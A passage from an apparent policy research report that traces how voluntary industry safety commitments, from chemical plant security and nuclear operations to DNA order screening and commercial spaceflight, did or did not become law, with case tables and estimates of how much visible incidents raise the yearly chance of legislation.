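The programme did seem to protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. This suggests a voluntary code can weaken the political effect of the next accident, whether or not it makes plants cleaner. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still makes Responsible Care a condition of membership and presents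 it as a way to avoid "unnecessary and duplicative" regulation.

### A security law that expired

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people feared that terrorists would strike a chemical plant next. An Army study estimated that one successful attack could endanger up to 2.4 million people. The trade association added a security code to Responsible Care in 2002. Members had to sort their plants into four levels of risk, assess each plant's weaknesses, fix them and have an outsider confirm the work. An industry representative later told the Senate that members had spent more than $17 billion on security under the code.

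Senator Jon Corzine introduced a chemical security bill in October 2001, but the industry opposed it and it never became law. Congress did not legislate until October 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security issued its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in April 2007. Von Knebel finds that CFATS closely followed the industry's code, including its levels of risk and the name of the "security vulnerability assessment". The main difference was that federal inspectors, rather than outsiders chosen by the company, checked the plants.

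CFATS is one of the clearest examples of hardening, because the government took over an existing code and could fine companies or close plants that broke it. No terrorist attack on an American chemical plant preceded it, and the 2001 attacks hit a different industry five years earlier, so CFATS is anticipatory under the recording rules. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that commitments become law only after some shock the whole public notices, since hardly anyone would have worried about chemical plants in 2006 without the 2001 attacks.

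The law was temporary, so Congress had to keep extending it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. The authority expired on 28 July, and Homeland Security could no longer inspect plants under the programme or make them follow their security plans. The industry had by then come to support the law and asked Congress to restore it.

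A legal duty on about 3,200 high-risk plants had become a voluntary practice again, although almost every House member who voted wanted to keep the duty. A forecaster should therefore check whether a safety law has an expiry date. If it does, a lack of incidents can put the law at risk, because legislators have little reason to hurry to renew it.

### Three Mile Island and the nuclear industry

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led to stricter voluntary control and stricter regulation at the same time. A valve had stuck open and operators had misread the situation. Much the same thing had happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, without serious damage, but the industry had no good system for passing on such warnings, and the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

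In December 1979 US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends experienced staff to inspect plants, grades each plant and spreads lessons from near misses. It shares the grades with the heads of the other utilities but not with the public, so an executive whose plant does badly has to face colleagues who know that another serious accident anywhere could close their reactors too.

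INPO can also turn to the government. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) also concludes that industry bodies were key to improving safety in nuclear power and aviation.

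The comparison with Responsible Care suggests that the threat of punishment matters, but the two programs also differed in other ways. INPO had far fewer members, and regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to a cheaper rival. The NRC was also tightening its own rules while nuclear safety improved, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed.

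In August 1980 the NRC issued a rule requiring plants to have adequate emergency plans for the surrounding area, usually out to about ten miles. A federal task force had proposed planning zones of that size in December 1978, three months before the accident. The NRC therefore already had a proposal when the accident happened, as well as the authority to adopt it, much as TSA did for pipelines in 2021. It still took 17 months after the accident to issue the rule, partly because it followed the normal process for making a permanent rule.

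The nuclear industry's response doesn't fit the theory that companies regulate themselves to avoid government regulation. The utilities created INPO when new rules were already coming, and INPO depended on the regulator's power to punish. After an accident, a voluntary commitment can therefore become stronger without being replaced by a law or preventing one.

### Which promises came before the law

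Only boilers and the 1938 drug law roughly follow the commonly assumed sequence of a promise, an accident and then a law. Insurers had inspected factory boilers for almost 40 years before the Brockton explosion. For medicines, doctors ran the voluntary control. Since 1905, a council of the American Medical Association had reviewed drugs that companies chose to submit, and Massengill sold its elixir without the council's approval.

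In the chemical industry, an incident usually came first and prompted a voluntary commitment, which then partly or wholly became law. This happened with emergency planning after Bhopal and with plant security after 2001. Aviation had a draft code before the 1926 law, but no single accident explains that law. The nuclear industry made its main commitment after the accident, at the same time as the new rules.

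| Field | Drug law, 1938 | Drug law, 1962 | Massachusetts boiler rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | AMA review of drugs, from 1905 | Few; some companies ran careful trials | Insurers' inspections, from 1866 |
| Ready proposal | Copeland's bill, June 1933, without safety approval before sale | Kefauver's bill, 1961 | Insurers' and manufacturers' specifications |
| Incident | Elixir deaths, September–October 1937; close match | Thalidomide, major US news from July 1962; partial match | Brockton, March 1905; Lynn, 1906; close match |
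| Law | 25 June 1938; proof of safety; seizure and criminal penalties | Passed 10 October 1962; proof of effectiveness; no sale without approval | 1907; binding rules for boilers |
| Entry into force | Safety clause at once; most of the rest June 1939 | In stages from October 1962 | As the board issued its rules, from 1907 |
| Verdict | Safety clause reactive; effect on the rest uncertain | Reactive: Kefauver used the scandal to revive his bill | Unclear under the two-year rule; probably reactive |

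| Field | Air Commerce Act | Federal Aviation Act | Nuclear emergency planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Draft safety code, early 1920s | Few on collisions | Few before the accident; INPO from December 1979 |
| Ready proposal | Aviation bills from the early 1920s | Warning in 1955, but no bill; single agency proposed May 1957 | Task force report, December 1978 |
| Incident | Many crashes; no single trigger | Grand Canyon, June 1956; two collisions, April and May 1958; close match | Three Mile Island, March 1979; warning without harm, but enormous publicity |
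| Law | 20 May 1926; licences for pilots and aircraft; fines | 23 August 1958; mainly a new agency with wider powers | NRC rule, August 1980; fines or shutdown |
| Entry into force | From late 1926 | By the end of 1958 | November 1980 |
| Verdict | Unclear: the industry wanted the law | Reactive, but mostly a change of regulator | Followed a public shock without visible harm; counts against the strict necessity claim |

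| Field | Chemical reporting and planning law | Clean Air Act accident rules | CFATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | CMA emergency planning programme, 1985 | Responsible Care, from the late 1980s | Industry security code, 2002 |
| Ready proposal | None identified from before Bhopal | Responsible Care's own practices | Corzine's bill, October 2001; the security code |
| Incident | Bhopal, December 1984; close match for planning, weak for annual reports | Bhopal; Phillips explosion, October 1989; close match | None at a US chemical plant; attacks of September 2001 on other targets |
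| Law | 17 October 1986; reports and emergency planning; fines | 15 November 1990; hazard assessments and accident plans; fines | October 2006; security assessments and plans; fines or closure |
| Entry into force | In stages from 1987 | June 1999 for most plants | June 2007; expired 28 July 2023 |
| Verdict | Planning reactive; annual reports unclear | Unclear: small part of a much larger law | Anticipatory, after a shock in another industry; reversed in 2023 |

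## Rules that came without an accident, and promises that never became law

Binding security rules for American power grids followed the 2003 blackout, and those for chemical plants followed the attacks of September 2001, though neither industry had itself been attacked. The laws on emergency braking in American cars and embryo research in Britain are harder to reconcile with the claim that a visible incident is necessary, because no disaster prompted either one. Other safety practices stayed voluntary for decades, even where companies wanted a law.

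### Automatic braking in American cars

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. In January 2016 consumer advocates petitioned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, to require it. Two months later NHTSA instead announced a voluntary pledge it had negotiated with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. Twenty carmakers, which sold almost all new cars in the United States, agreed to fit the technology to at least 95 percent of their lighter vehicles by 2023 and to include heavier pickups and vans by 2026. NHTSA expected the pledge to get results three years sooner than a formal rule, and in 2017 it rejected the petition.

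The automatic braking pledge required little. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. All 20 companies met the target for lighter vehicles several years ago and the final target in 2026.

In November 2021 Congress passed an infrastructure law with hundreds of provisions, one of which required NHTSA to mandate automatic braking on all new passenger vehicles. No particular crash explains this provision. The best-known candidate is a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian after Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. But that crash came more than three and a half years before the law, and the debate it started was about self-driving cars. About 43,000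 people died on American roads in 2021, so ordinary crashes are too common to count as visible incidents here.

NHTSA's May 2024 standard requires far more than the pledge did. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Carmakers asked for changes, and in November 2024 NHTSA clarified a few details and refused the other requests, according to its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The industry's main trade association sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

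The original compliance date for large manufacturers was 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031. NHTSA explains in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that current systems still struggle at high speed and in low light. Despite that title, the delay is only a proposal, open to public comment for 60 days. If NHTSA adopts it, the standard will bind large carmakers fifteen and a half years after their pledge.

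Low compliance costs and wide adoption made the law easier to pass, as an accident might have done. By 2021 most new cars already had the equipment, so few companies had a reason to fight a law that required it. Companies did fight the more demanding requirement that NHTSA wrote afterwards. Wildeford argues that a voluntary trial makes a law easier to pass, which fits this case, but only for the level of safety that companies had already tried.

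### Embryo research in Britain

In July 1978 Louise Brown, the first baby conceived outside the body, was born in England. The technique also produced embryos that doctors did not implant, and scientists wanted to study them. No British law covered such research. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended a licensing body set up by law, and a criminal ban on keeping an embryo for research for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about that time the embryo develops the "primitive streak", the first sign of the future body's axis, and can no longer split into twins. A limit set in days was also easy for anyone to check.

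The government did not legislate at once. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have prohibited embryo research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the time for debate. That spring the Medical Research Council, a public funding body, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists created the Voluntary Licensing Authority. It inspected clinics and laboratories and approved research within Warnock's 14-day limit, but it had no legal power to stop anyone. In 1989 it changed its name to the Interim Licensing Authority to show that it expected a law to replace it.

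The government's eventual bill gave members of Parliament a choice of two clauses, one banning embryo research and one allowing it under licence. On 23 April 1990 the Commons chose licensing by 364 votes to 193. Four days earlier, doctors in London had published a report of the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid inherited disease. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law on 1 November 1990, and a new public authority took over licensing in August 1991. Research beyond the 14-day limit is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

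Britain's law on embryo research was anticipatory, like the EU's AI Act and the first American state laws on frontier AI. Embryo research had hurt nobody. A trusted inquiry proposed the rule, and a voluntary body then spent more than five years showing that it worked. Scientists also had a strong reason to want a law, since the most likely alternative was a ban. The case doesn't refute the weaker claim that law needs some public shock, because Louise Brown's birth made headlines around the world. But here the shock was a success and came twelve years before the law.

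Few companies stood to lose money from the British rules, and members of Parliament voted by conscience rather than along party lines. An industry that expects a law to cost it billions may behave differently from researchers who feared losing their field altogether.

### Default passwords and the Mirai attack

In autumn 2016 a malicious program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers. It got in by trying about 60 common combinations of factory-set usernames and passwords. On 21 October attackers used the captured devices to flood traffic to Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. People across the United States and Europe lost access to Twitter, Netflix and other popular sites for much of the day.

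The British government published a voluntary code of 13 guidelines for makers of connected devices in October 2018. Seven months later it began consulting on whether to make the top three compulsory, and Parliament made them compulsory in the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act of 6 December 2022. Since 29 April 2024, manufacturers have had to avoid using the same default password on every device, tell buyers how to report a security flaw, and state how long they will provide security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

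The law sets no minimum period for updates, so a company that openly offers them for only a few months can comply. The password rule is stricter and closely matches the weakness that Mirai exploited.

Mirai probably prompted the code, but the law came more than six years after the attack, far outside the two-year window. By then ministers argued mainly that too few manufacturers followed the code. In 2021 the government said about one in five met basic security requirements. American carmakers, by contrast, made a law easier to pass by keeping their promise, so the level of compliance alone doesn't predict whether a promise will become law. In both cases the first legal duty was cheap to meet, which may matter more.

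California acted faster. Its law on connected devices requires reasonable security and treats unique passwords as one way to provide it. The bill's sponsor introduced it four months after the Dyn attack, and the governor signed it on 28 September 2018, just under two years after the attack. The law was probably a response to the attack, although insecure toys that recorded children were also in the news at the time.

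The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers much more than the British law, including most software as well as connected hardware. Manufacturers must design products securely and fix weaknesses for a stated support period, usually at least five years. The Commission proposed it in September 2022, and the EU adopted it on 23 October 2024. Under the regulation, duties to report weaknesses that attackers are already using apply from 11 September 2026, and the rest apply from 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover.

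The Commission cited earlier attacks, such as the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, but it also argued that differing national rules would divide the European market and that buyers could not tell secure products from insecure ones. Concern about differing rules had more influence here than on breach notification in the United States, partly because removing barriers between member states is one of the EU's central purposes.

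### Genetic engineering after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a modified bacterium might escape and cause disease. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume the work with precautions that matched the danger of each experiment.

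The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. A laboratory that broke them could lose its NIH grants. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money.

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977, several of which would have extended the guidelines to everyone. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission and let cities and states set stricter rules. A rival bill in the House would have overridden most local rules. Biologists lobbied hard against Kennedy's version, and new experiments suggested that the weakened bacteria commonly used in laboratories were very unlikely to spread disease. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in September 1977. The bills of 1978 failed too, and NIH began to relax the guidelines.

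No accident happened and Congress passed no law, as we would expect if such laws come only after visible incidents. But the danger also came to seem smaller, which would have weakened the case for legislation anyway. We can't tell from the failure in Congress whether the lack of an accident or the reduced sense of danger mattered more.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Britain did legislate. In February 1977 Cambridge, home to Harvard and MIT, made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, with daily fines for breaches. From August 1978 British law required laboratories to notify the authorities before they did genetic manipulation. Recombinant DNA had harmed nobody in either country, so both rules count against the claim. They also suggest that whether a promise becomes law can depend on which legislature considers it, since the Cambridge city council had fewer interests to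 reconcile than Congress did.

Half a century after Asilomar, the NIH guidelines are still in use, and they remain mainly a condition of funding. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) notes that NIH renamed them in 2013 to include synthetic DNA explicitly.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can now order DNA online from companies that build it chemically. A careful supplier compares each order with the genomes of dangerous viruses and bacteria and checks who the customer is. Two events that harmed no one drew attention to the risk. In 2002 scientists in New York announced that they had built a working poliovirus from DNA they had bought. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order 78 letters of the 185,000-letter smallpox genome for delivery to a house in London.

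Seven suppliers formed a consortium that summer. Epstein and colleagues report that the suppliers wanted sound regulation in place before anything bad happened. They also wanted to avoid another law like the one Congress passed in 2004, which made it a crime to build the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. Its definition of the virus was so broad that it arguably covered the harmless relative used in the vaccine, and suppliers feared that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices.

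Price competition soon gave DNA suppliers a reason to weaken their promises. Human experts checked suspicious orders, which was expensive while the price of DNA was falling. In the summer of 2009, two of the largest suppliers proposed a cheaper, fully automated check against a preselected list of sequences, which they would keep up to date. Critics said this would be less effective, and the companies withdrew the proposal by September. In November, both companies and three others announced a shared protocol for checking sequences and customers.

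In December 2006 a federal advisory board had already recommended a stronger rule, with common mandatory standards and federal research money tied to suppliers that met them. Officials from several agencies instead chose voluntary guidance, which the government could update easily and would not need inspectors to enforce. The government published that guidance in 2010. No funding condition followed until April 2024, when the Biden administration issued one under a 2023 executive order.

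It did not last long. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank, titled its analysis, explains the new duties. From October 2027, when the policy is fully in force, anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These must screen every order of at least 50 DNA letters, verify customers and report suspicious orders. A breach can cost a researcher or institution its funding for up to five years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

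The policy's penalties fall on buyers who take federal money, and suppliers can still legally sell unscreened DNA to everyone else. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. A future president can also revise the policy without Congress. Screening therefore has roughly the same legal status as the NIH guidelines had in 1976, but with tougher sanctions.

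Bills in both chambers of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would go further. A Republican and a Democrat introduced the Senate bill in January 2026. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), it is the first bipartisan bill to require private-sector screening. Neither bill had become law by the time the White House acted. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

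Major suppliers support a law for the whole market because those that screen compete with others that avoid the expense. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reported that scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in June 2026. Yet two decades of industry support have not produced a general statute. Mehta and Hopkins blame congressional gridlock and disputes over which committees and agencies are responsible. They count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018, which they take as evidence of momentum. But many of those actions are letters, reports and failed bills, so the count measures attention better than progress towards a law.

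The European Union may be the first to make synthetic DNA screening compulsory. In December 2025 the Commission proposed requiring it of every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the proposal to be adopted in 2027. New Zealand's bill is stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms, and Britain has only voluntary guidance. If the EU adopts its proposal before anyone has used synthetic DNA in an attack, it will have turned an industry's safety practice into law because of warnings alone.

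Voluntary screening leaves large gaps. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, cite data showing that only a small fraction of more than 700 suppliers worldwide have a publicly identifiable screening system. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, point out that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because new techniques let scientists assemble genomes from short fragments. A law that copied the 2009 protocol would now miss part of the danger.

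### A law that waits for a death

Congress based the law on commercial spaceflight on the idea that safety rules should follow accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses private launches and protects people on the ground, but since 2004 Congress has barred it from proposing most rules to protect the people on board. Companies must warn passengers in writing about the risks and tell them that the government has not certified the spacecraft.

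The exception applies when a design feature or operating practice has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or has contributed to an unplanned event that posed a high risk of either. The FAA may then propose a rule, but it must describe the event that justifies the rule. A close call is enough, even if nobody outside the company hears of it, so the provision is less strict than the necessity claim.

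Supporters call the ban a "learning period", in which a young industry can develop its own standards before the government imposes any. It was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* gives the current expiry date as 1 January 2028.

The exception has applied once, after Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke apart over California during a test flight on 31 October 2014, killing one pilot and injuring the other. The FAA issued no new rules, and the crash investigators did not recommend any, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). Thirteen months after the crash, Congress extended the ban by eight years. The accident may have caused so little pressure for a rule because the victims were professional test pilots and no paying passenger had yet been hurt.

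Some companies already face stricter demands by contract. To carry NASA's astronauts, a company must show that its design's estimated chance of losing the crew is no more than 1 in 270, but private passengers get no such guarantee.

In 2023 the FAA said it was ready to start writing rules, while the main industry groups wanted more time to develop voluntary standards. The agency expected to take about five years to get from its first consultation, in April 2023, to a final rule. It normally can't propose a general passenger-safety rule before 2028, so a final one is unlikely before the end of the decade, and another extension of that restriction would delay it further. Companies have flown more crewed missions since 2021 than in the previous 17 years, so an accident or close call could still happen before there is a rule.

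### Case records

| Field | US emergency braking | British embryo research | British connected devices | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Pledge by 20 carmakers, March 2016 | Voluntary Licensing Authority, 1985 | Government's voluntary code, October 2018 | Voluntary security standards |
| Ready proposal | Petition to NHTSA, January 2016 | Warnock report, July 1984 | None identified from before Mirai | Commission proposal, September 2022 |
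| Incident | Many crashes; no single trigger | None | Mirai, October 2016; close match for passwords | WannaCry and others; no single trigger |
| Law | Statute, November 2021; standard, May 2024; fines and recalls | 1 November 1990; licences and 14-day limit; prison | 6 December 2022; three security duties; fines | 23 October 2024; secure design, updates and reporting; fines |
| Entry into force | September 2029; NHTSA has proposed September 2031 | August 1991 | 29 April 2024 | September 2026 for reporting; December 2027 for the rest |
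| Verdict | Unclear: crashes were familiar, but adoption and low cost eased the law's passage | Anticipatory: a trusted inquiry and fear of a ban | Unclear: Mirai led to the code, and poor compliance to the law | Unclear: past attacks and fear of a patchwork |

| Field | US recombinant DNA research | US DNA order screening | US commercial spaceflight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Asilomar agreement, February 1975 | Industry protocol, November 2009 | Voluntary standards and FAA's recommended practices |
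| Ready proposal | Bills of 1977 and 1978 | Advisory board's recommendations, December 2006 | None as a draft rule |
| Incident | None | Warnings without harm, 2002 and 2006 | SpaceShipTwo, October 2014; close match |
| Law | No general federal law; NIH funding condition, June 1976 | No general federal law; funding conditions, April 2024 and November 2026 | No general passenger-safety rules; Congress bars most of them until 2028 |
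| Entry into force | None for privately funded work | Current funding condition fully in force October 2027 | None |
| Verdict | Still voluntary outside federal funding, though Cambridge made the guidelines binding in 1977 | Still voluntary for suppliers; funding condition anticipatory | Still voluntary, despite a fatal accident that allowed the FAA to act |

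## Counting the cases: how much an incident changes, and how long law takes

The regimes from steam boilers to synthetic DNA give us 26 cases, counting the 49 later state breach laws as one and the power grid's reliability and cyber standards as two. In 15 of them, somebody adopted a voluntary practice at a roughly known date, so we can trace whether it later became law. We know about ten others only because a law resulted. We know about the last, a general federal breach law, because Congress repeatedly failed to pass it.

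The table gives lags in months unless otherwise noted. A dash means the case has no clear incident, no ready proposal or no single date. Where several incidents preceded a law, the lags are counted from the last one that closely matched it.

| Case | Began as | Law | Proposal to incident | Incident to law | Law to force | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid reliability | Promise | 2005 | About 6 years | 24 | 22 | Reactive |
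| Grid cyber security | Promise | 2008 | – | – | Phased | Anticipatory |
| Pipeline security | Promise | 2021 | About 9 years | 20 days | 1 day | Reactive |
| Water security | Promise | None | – | – | – | Still voluntary |
| Drug safety | Promise | 1938 | – | 8 | At once | Reactive |
| Massachusetts boilers | Promise | 1907 | – | About 2 years | Phased | Unclear |
| Chemical emergency planning | Promise | 1986 | – | 22 | A few | Reactive |
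| Chemical accident prevention | Promise | 1990 | – | 13 | 103 | Unclear |
| Chemical plant security | Promise | 2006 | – | – | 8 | Anticipatory; expired 2023 |
| Emergency braking | Promise | 2021 | – | – | 94 | Unclear |
| British embryo research | Promise | 1990 | – | – | 9 | Anticipatory |
| British connected devices | Promise | 2022 | – | 74 | 17 | Unclear |
| Recombinant DNA | Promise | None | – | – | – | Still voluntary |
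| DNA order screening | Promise | None | – | – | – | Still voluntary |
| Commercial spaceflight | Promise | None | – | – | – | Still voluntary |
| California breach notices | Law | 2002 | – | 4 | 9 | Reactive |
| Other states' breach notices | Law | 2005–2018 | 29 | Under 1 year to 13 years | Varies | Reactive as a group |
| Federal breach notices | Failed bills | None | – | – | – | No law |
| CIRCIA | Law | 2022 | 14 | 10 | Almost 56 by November 2026 | Reactive |
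| NIS | Law | 2016 | – | – | 22 | Unclear |
| NIS2 | Law | 2022 | – | – | 22 | Unclear |
| Drug effectiveness | Law | 1962 | About 15 | 3 | At once, in stages | Reactive |
| Air Commerce Act | Law | 1926 | – | – | About 7 | Unclear |
| Federal Aviation Act | Law | 1958 | 12 | 3 | 4 | Reactive |
| Nuclear emergency planning | Law | 1980 | 3 | 17 | 3 | Public shock without visible harm |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law | 2024 | – | – | 38 | Unclear |

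### How many cases fit each claim

Eleven of the 15 promises were written into a total of 21 laws. If visible incidents are necessary, every one of those laws must have followed one. The number that did depends on what counts as an incident.

| What counts as an incident | 11 laws that began as promises | 10 other laws | All 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: a matching event in the previous two years that killed or badly hurt at least 20 people, or cut off an essential service to a million | 5 | 4 | 9 |
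| Standard: any matching visible incident in the previous two years | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Loose: any earlier public shock, however old or harmless, in any industry | 9 | 10 | 19 |

These counts are based only on dates, so they favor the claim. The standard count treats the EU's NIS directive as following an incident because hackers cut power in Ukraine before its adoption, although negotiators had already agreed on the main text. Nine laws still have no incident under the standard count, and two have none even under the loose count, one on emergency braking and one on embryo research. The loose definition is also useless for forecasting, because it counts the attacks of September 2001 as the incident behind a chemical plant law passed five years later.

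Norway and Sweden are further counterexamples. In 1928, Norway began requiring official approval before a medicine could be sold, and Sweden did the same in 1935, according to *Less Is More*, a history of Norwegian drug regulation. It describes the Norwegian system as a way to contain "a flood of drugs". The United States adopted a similar rule only after the elixir deaths of 1937.

The cases support the timing claim more strongly. Of the nine reactive laws, six had a proposal ready before the incident, and California's breach law probably did too. The exceptions are the drug safety clause of 1938 and chemical emergency planning. Under the strict definition, the count is five out of seven. Adding the nuclear rule, which followed an accident that visibly hurt nobody, to the original nine makes it eight out of ten, counting California. To predict what a law passed after an accident will contain,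 a forecaster can therefore read the bills that have already stalled.

In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland describes the harm that can follow when an incident prompts a law that has little to do with what the incident revealed. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into the new Department of Homeland Security. Birkland argues that the attacks had revealed little wrong with emergency management, since the response in New York and at the Pentagon had gone reasonably well, and that the move weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters.

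The acceleration claim needs rates, which only the promises can supply.

### How long each step takes

| Step | Cases with usable dates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready proposal to incident | 7 | 15 months | 3 months to about 9 years |
| Incident to law | 9 | 8 months | 20 days to 24 months |
| Law to entry into force | 18 | 9 months | At once to 103 months |

The middle row covers the reactive laws and the nuclear rule, but not the 49 states. Its upper limit is partly artificial, because we required much stronger evidence to count a law as reactive if it came more than two years after an incident. If we add the three unclear cases that had a plausible trigger (boilers, chemical accident prevention and British connected devices), the median rises to about a year and the longest lag to six years. The row also leaves out every incident that led to no law, so the eight-month figure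 applies only when a law follows and can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

Legislatures passed seven of those nine laws, taking a median of eight months, with a range of three to 24. Agencies that already had the power to act issued the other two. TSA issued its pipeline directive in 20 days, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took 17 months to issue its emergency planning rule, longer than most of the legislatures took. TSA was faster because it used an emergency power that let it skip public comment. Two cases are too few to show how quickly agencies generally act, and an agency may also decline to use its power, as the FAA did after the SpaceShipTwo crash.

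Agencies' speed advantage over Congress is clearer after the decision. One of the two agency rules took effect within a day and the other within three months. Congress often leaves the detailed duty to an agency, which can add months or years: eight months for chemical plant security, 22 for grid reliability, almost 56 and counting for CIRCIA, 94 for emergency braking and 103 for chemical accident prevention. If NHTSA adopts its proposed delay, the wait for emergency braking will be 118 months. By contrast, the drug safety clause of 1938 bound companies as soon as Roosevelt signed it.

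The median time from incident to a duty in force is 13 months for the seven legislative cases, though CIRCIA's duty is still not in force after five and a half years. Forecasts of when a law will pass and when companies must obey it can therefore differ by years.

### A yearly chance of becoming law

To estimate how much an incident matters, we can split the time each promise stays voluntary into the two years after a matching visible incident and all other years. We stop counting when the promise becomes law, or in December 2026 if it hasn't by then. The starting dates are approximate for pipelines and water (2002), the chemical industry's Responsible Care code (1988) and spaceflight (2004).

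Accounts of the 1938 drug law tend to leave out an earlier incident that belongs in this calculation. In 1930 a poisonous additive in "jake", a ginger extract that people drank for its alcohol during Prohibition, paralysed thousands of Americans. The 1938 requirement for safety tests before sale might have prevented this, but the FDA did not yet have that power. Policy did not change after the poisonings, according to *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*. Conservative neighbours, and even the victims, blamed the victims' behaviour. An association that claimed 30,000 members asked Congress for compensation and got none. In the 2002 California incident, by contrast, legislators were among the victims.

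| Promise | Years soon after an incident | Other years | When it became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid reliability | 6.0 | 31.2 | Soon after an incident |
| Grid cyber security | 0 | 4.5 | Other time |
| Pipeline security | 0.1 | 19.0 | Soon after an incident |
| Water security | 2.4 | 22.1 | Not yet |
| Drug safety | 2.7 | 30.5 | Soon after an incident |
| Massachusetts boilers | 2.0 | 39.0 | Other time |
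| Chemical emergency planning | 1.5 | 0 | Soon after an incident |
| Chemical accident prevention | 1.1 | 1.0 | Soon after an incident |
| Chemical plant security | 0 | 4.3 | Other time |
| Emergency braking | 0 | 5.7 | Other time |
| British embryo research | 0 | 5.6 | Other time |
| British connected devices | 0 | 4.1 | Other time |
| Recombinant DNA | 0 | 51.8 | Not yet |
| DNA order screening | 0 | 17.1 | Not yet |
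| Commercial spaceflight | 2.0 | 20.0 | Not yet |
| **Total** | **17.8** | **255.9** | **5 soon after an incident, 6 at other times** |

The arithmetic is short:

- Soon after an incident: 5 laws ÷ 17.8 years = 0.28 a year.
- At other times: 6 laws ÷ 255.9 years = 0.023 a year.

The first rate is about 12 times the second. A rate of 0.28 means the chance of a law is about 24 percent in one year (1 − *e*^−0.28) and 43 percent over two. At other times the chance is about 2 percent a year. A direct count gives a similar result. The promises in the table faced 11 incidents that happened at least two years ago, and five of these (45 percent) led to a law within two years. This count leaves out a twelfth incident, the water attacks of 2026, because two years have not yet passed.

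So slightly more than half of the incidents led to no law within two years, even though most of these incidents were large.

With so few laws, the estimates are very uncertain. If laws arrive independently at a steady rate, the standard 95 percent range is 9 to 66 laws per 100 years for the years after an incident, and about 1 to 5 for other years. The ratio of the two rates could be anywhere from 3 to 47. These ranges account only for chance, not for errors in choosing and dating the cases, which could easily be larger. The next table shows how changing one of those choices affects the estimates.

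| Assumption | Laws per 100 years, soon after an incident | Laws per 100 years, other times | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard definition | 28 | 2.3 | 12 |
| Strict definition of an incident | 37 | 2.3 | 16 |
| Three years after an incident instead of two | 25 | 2.0 | 13 |
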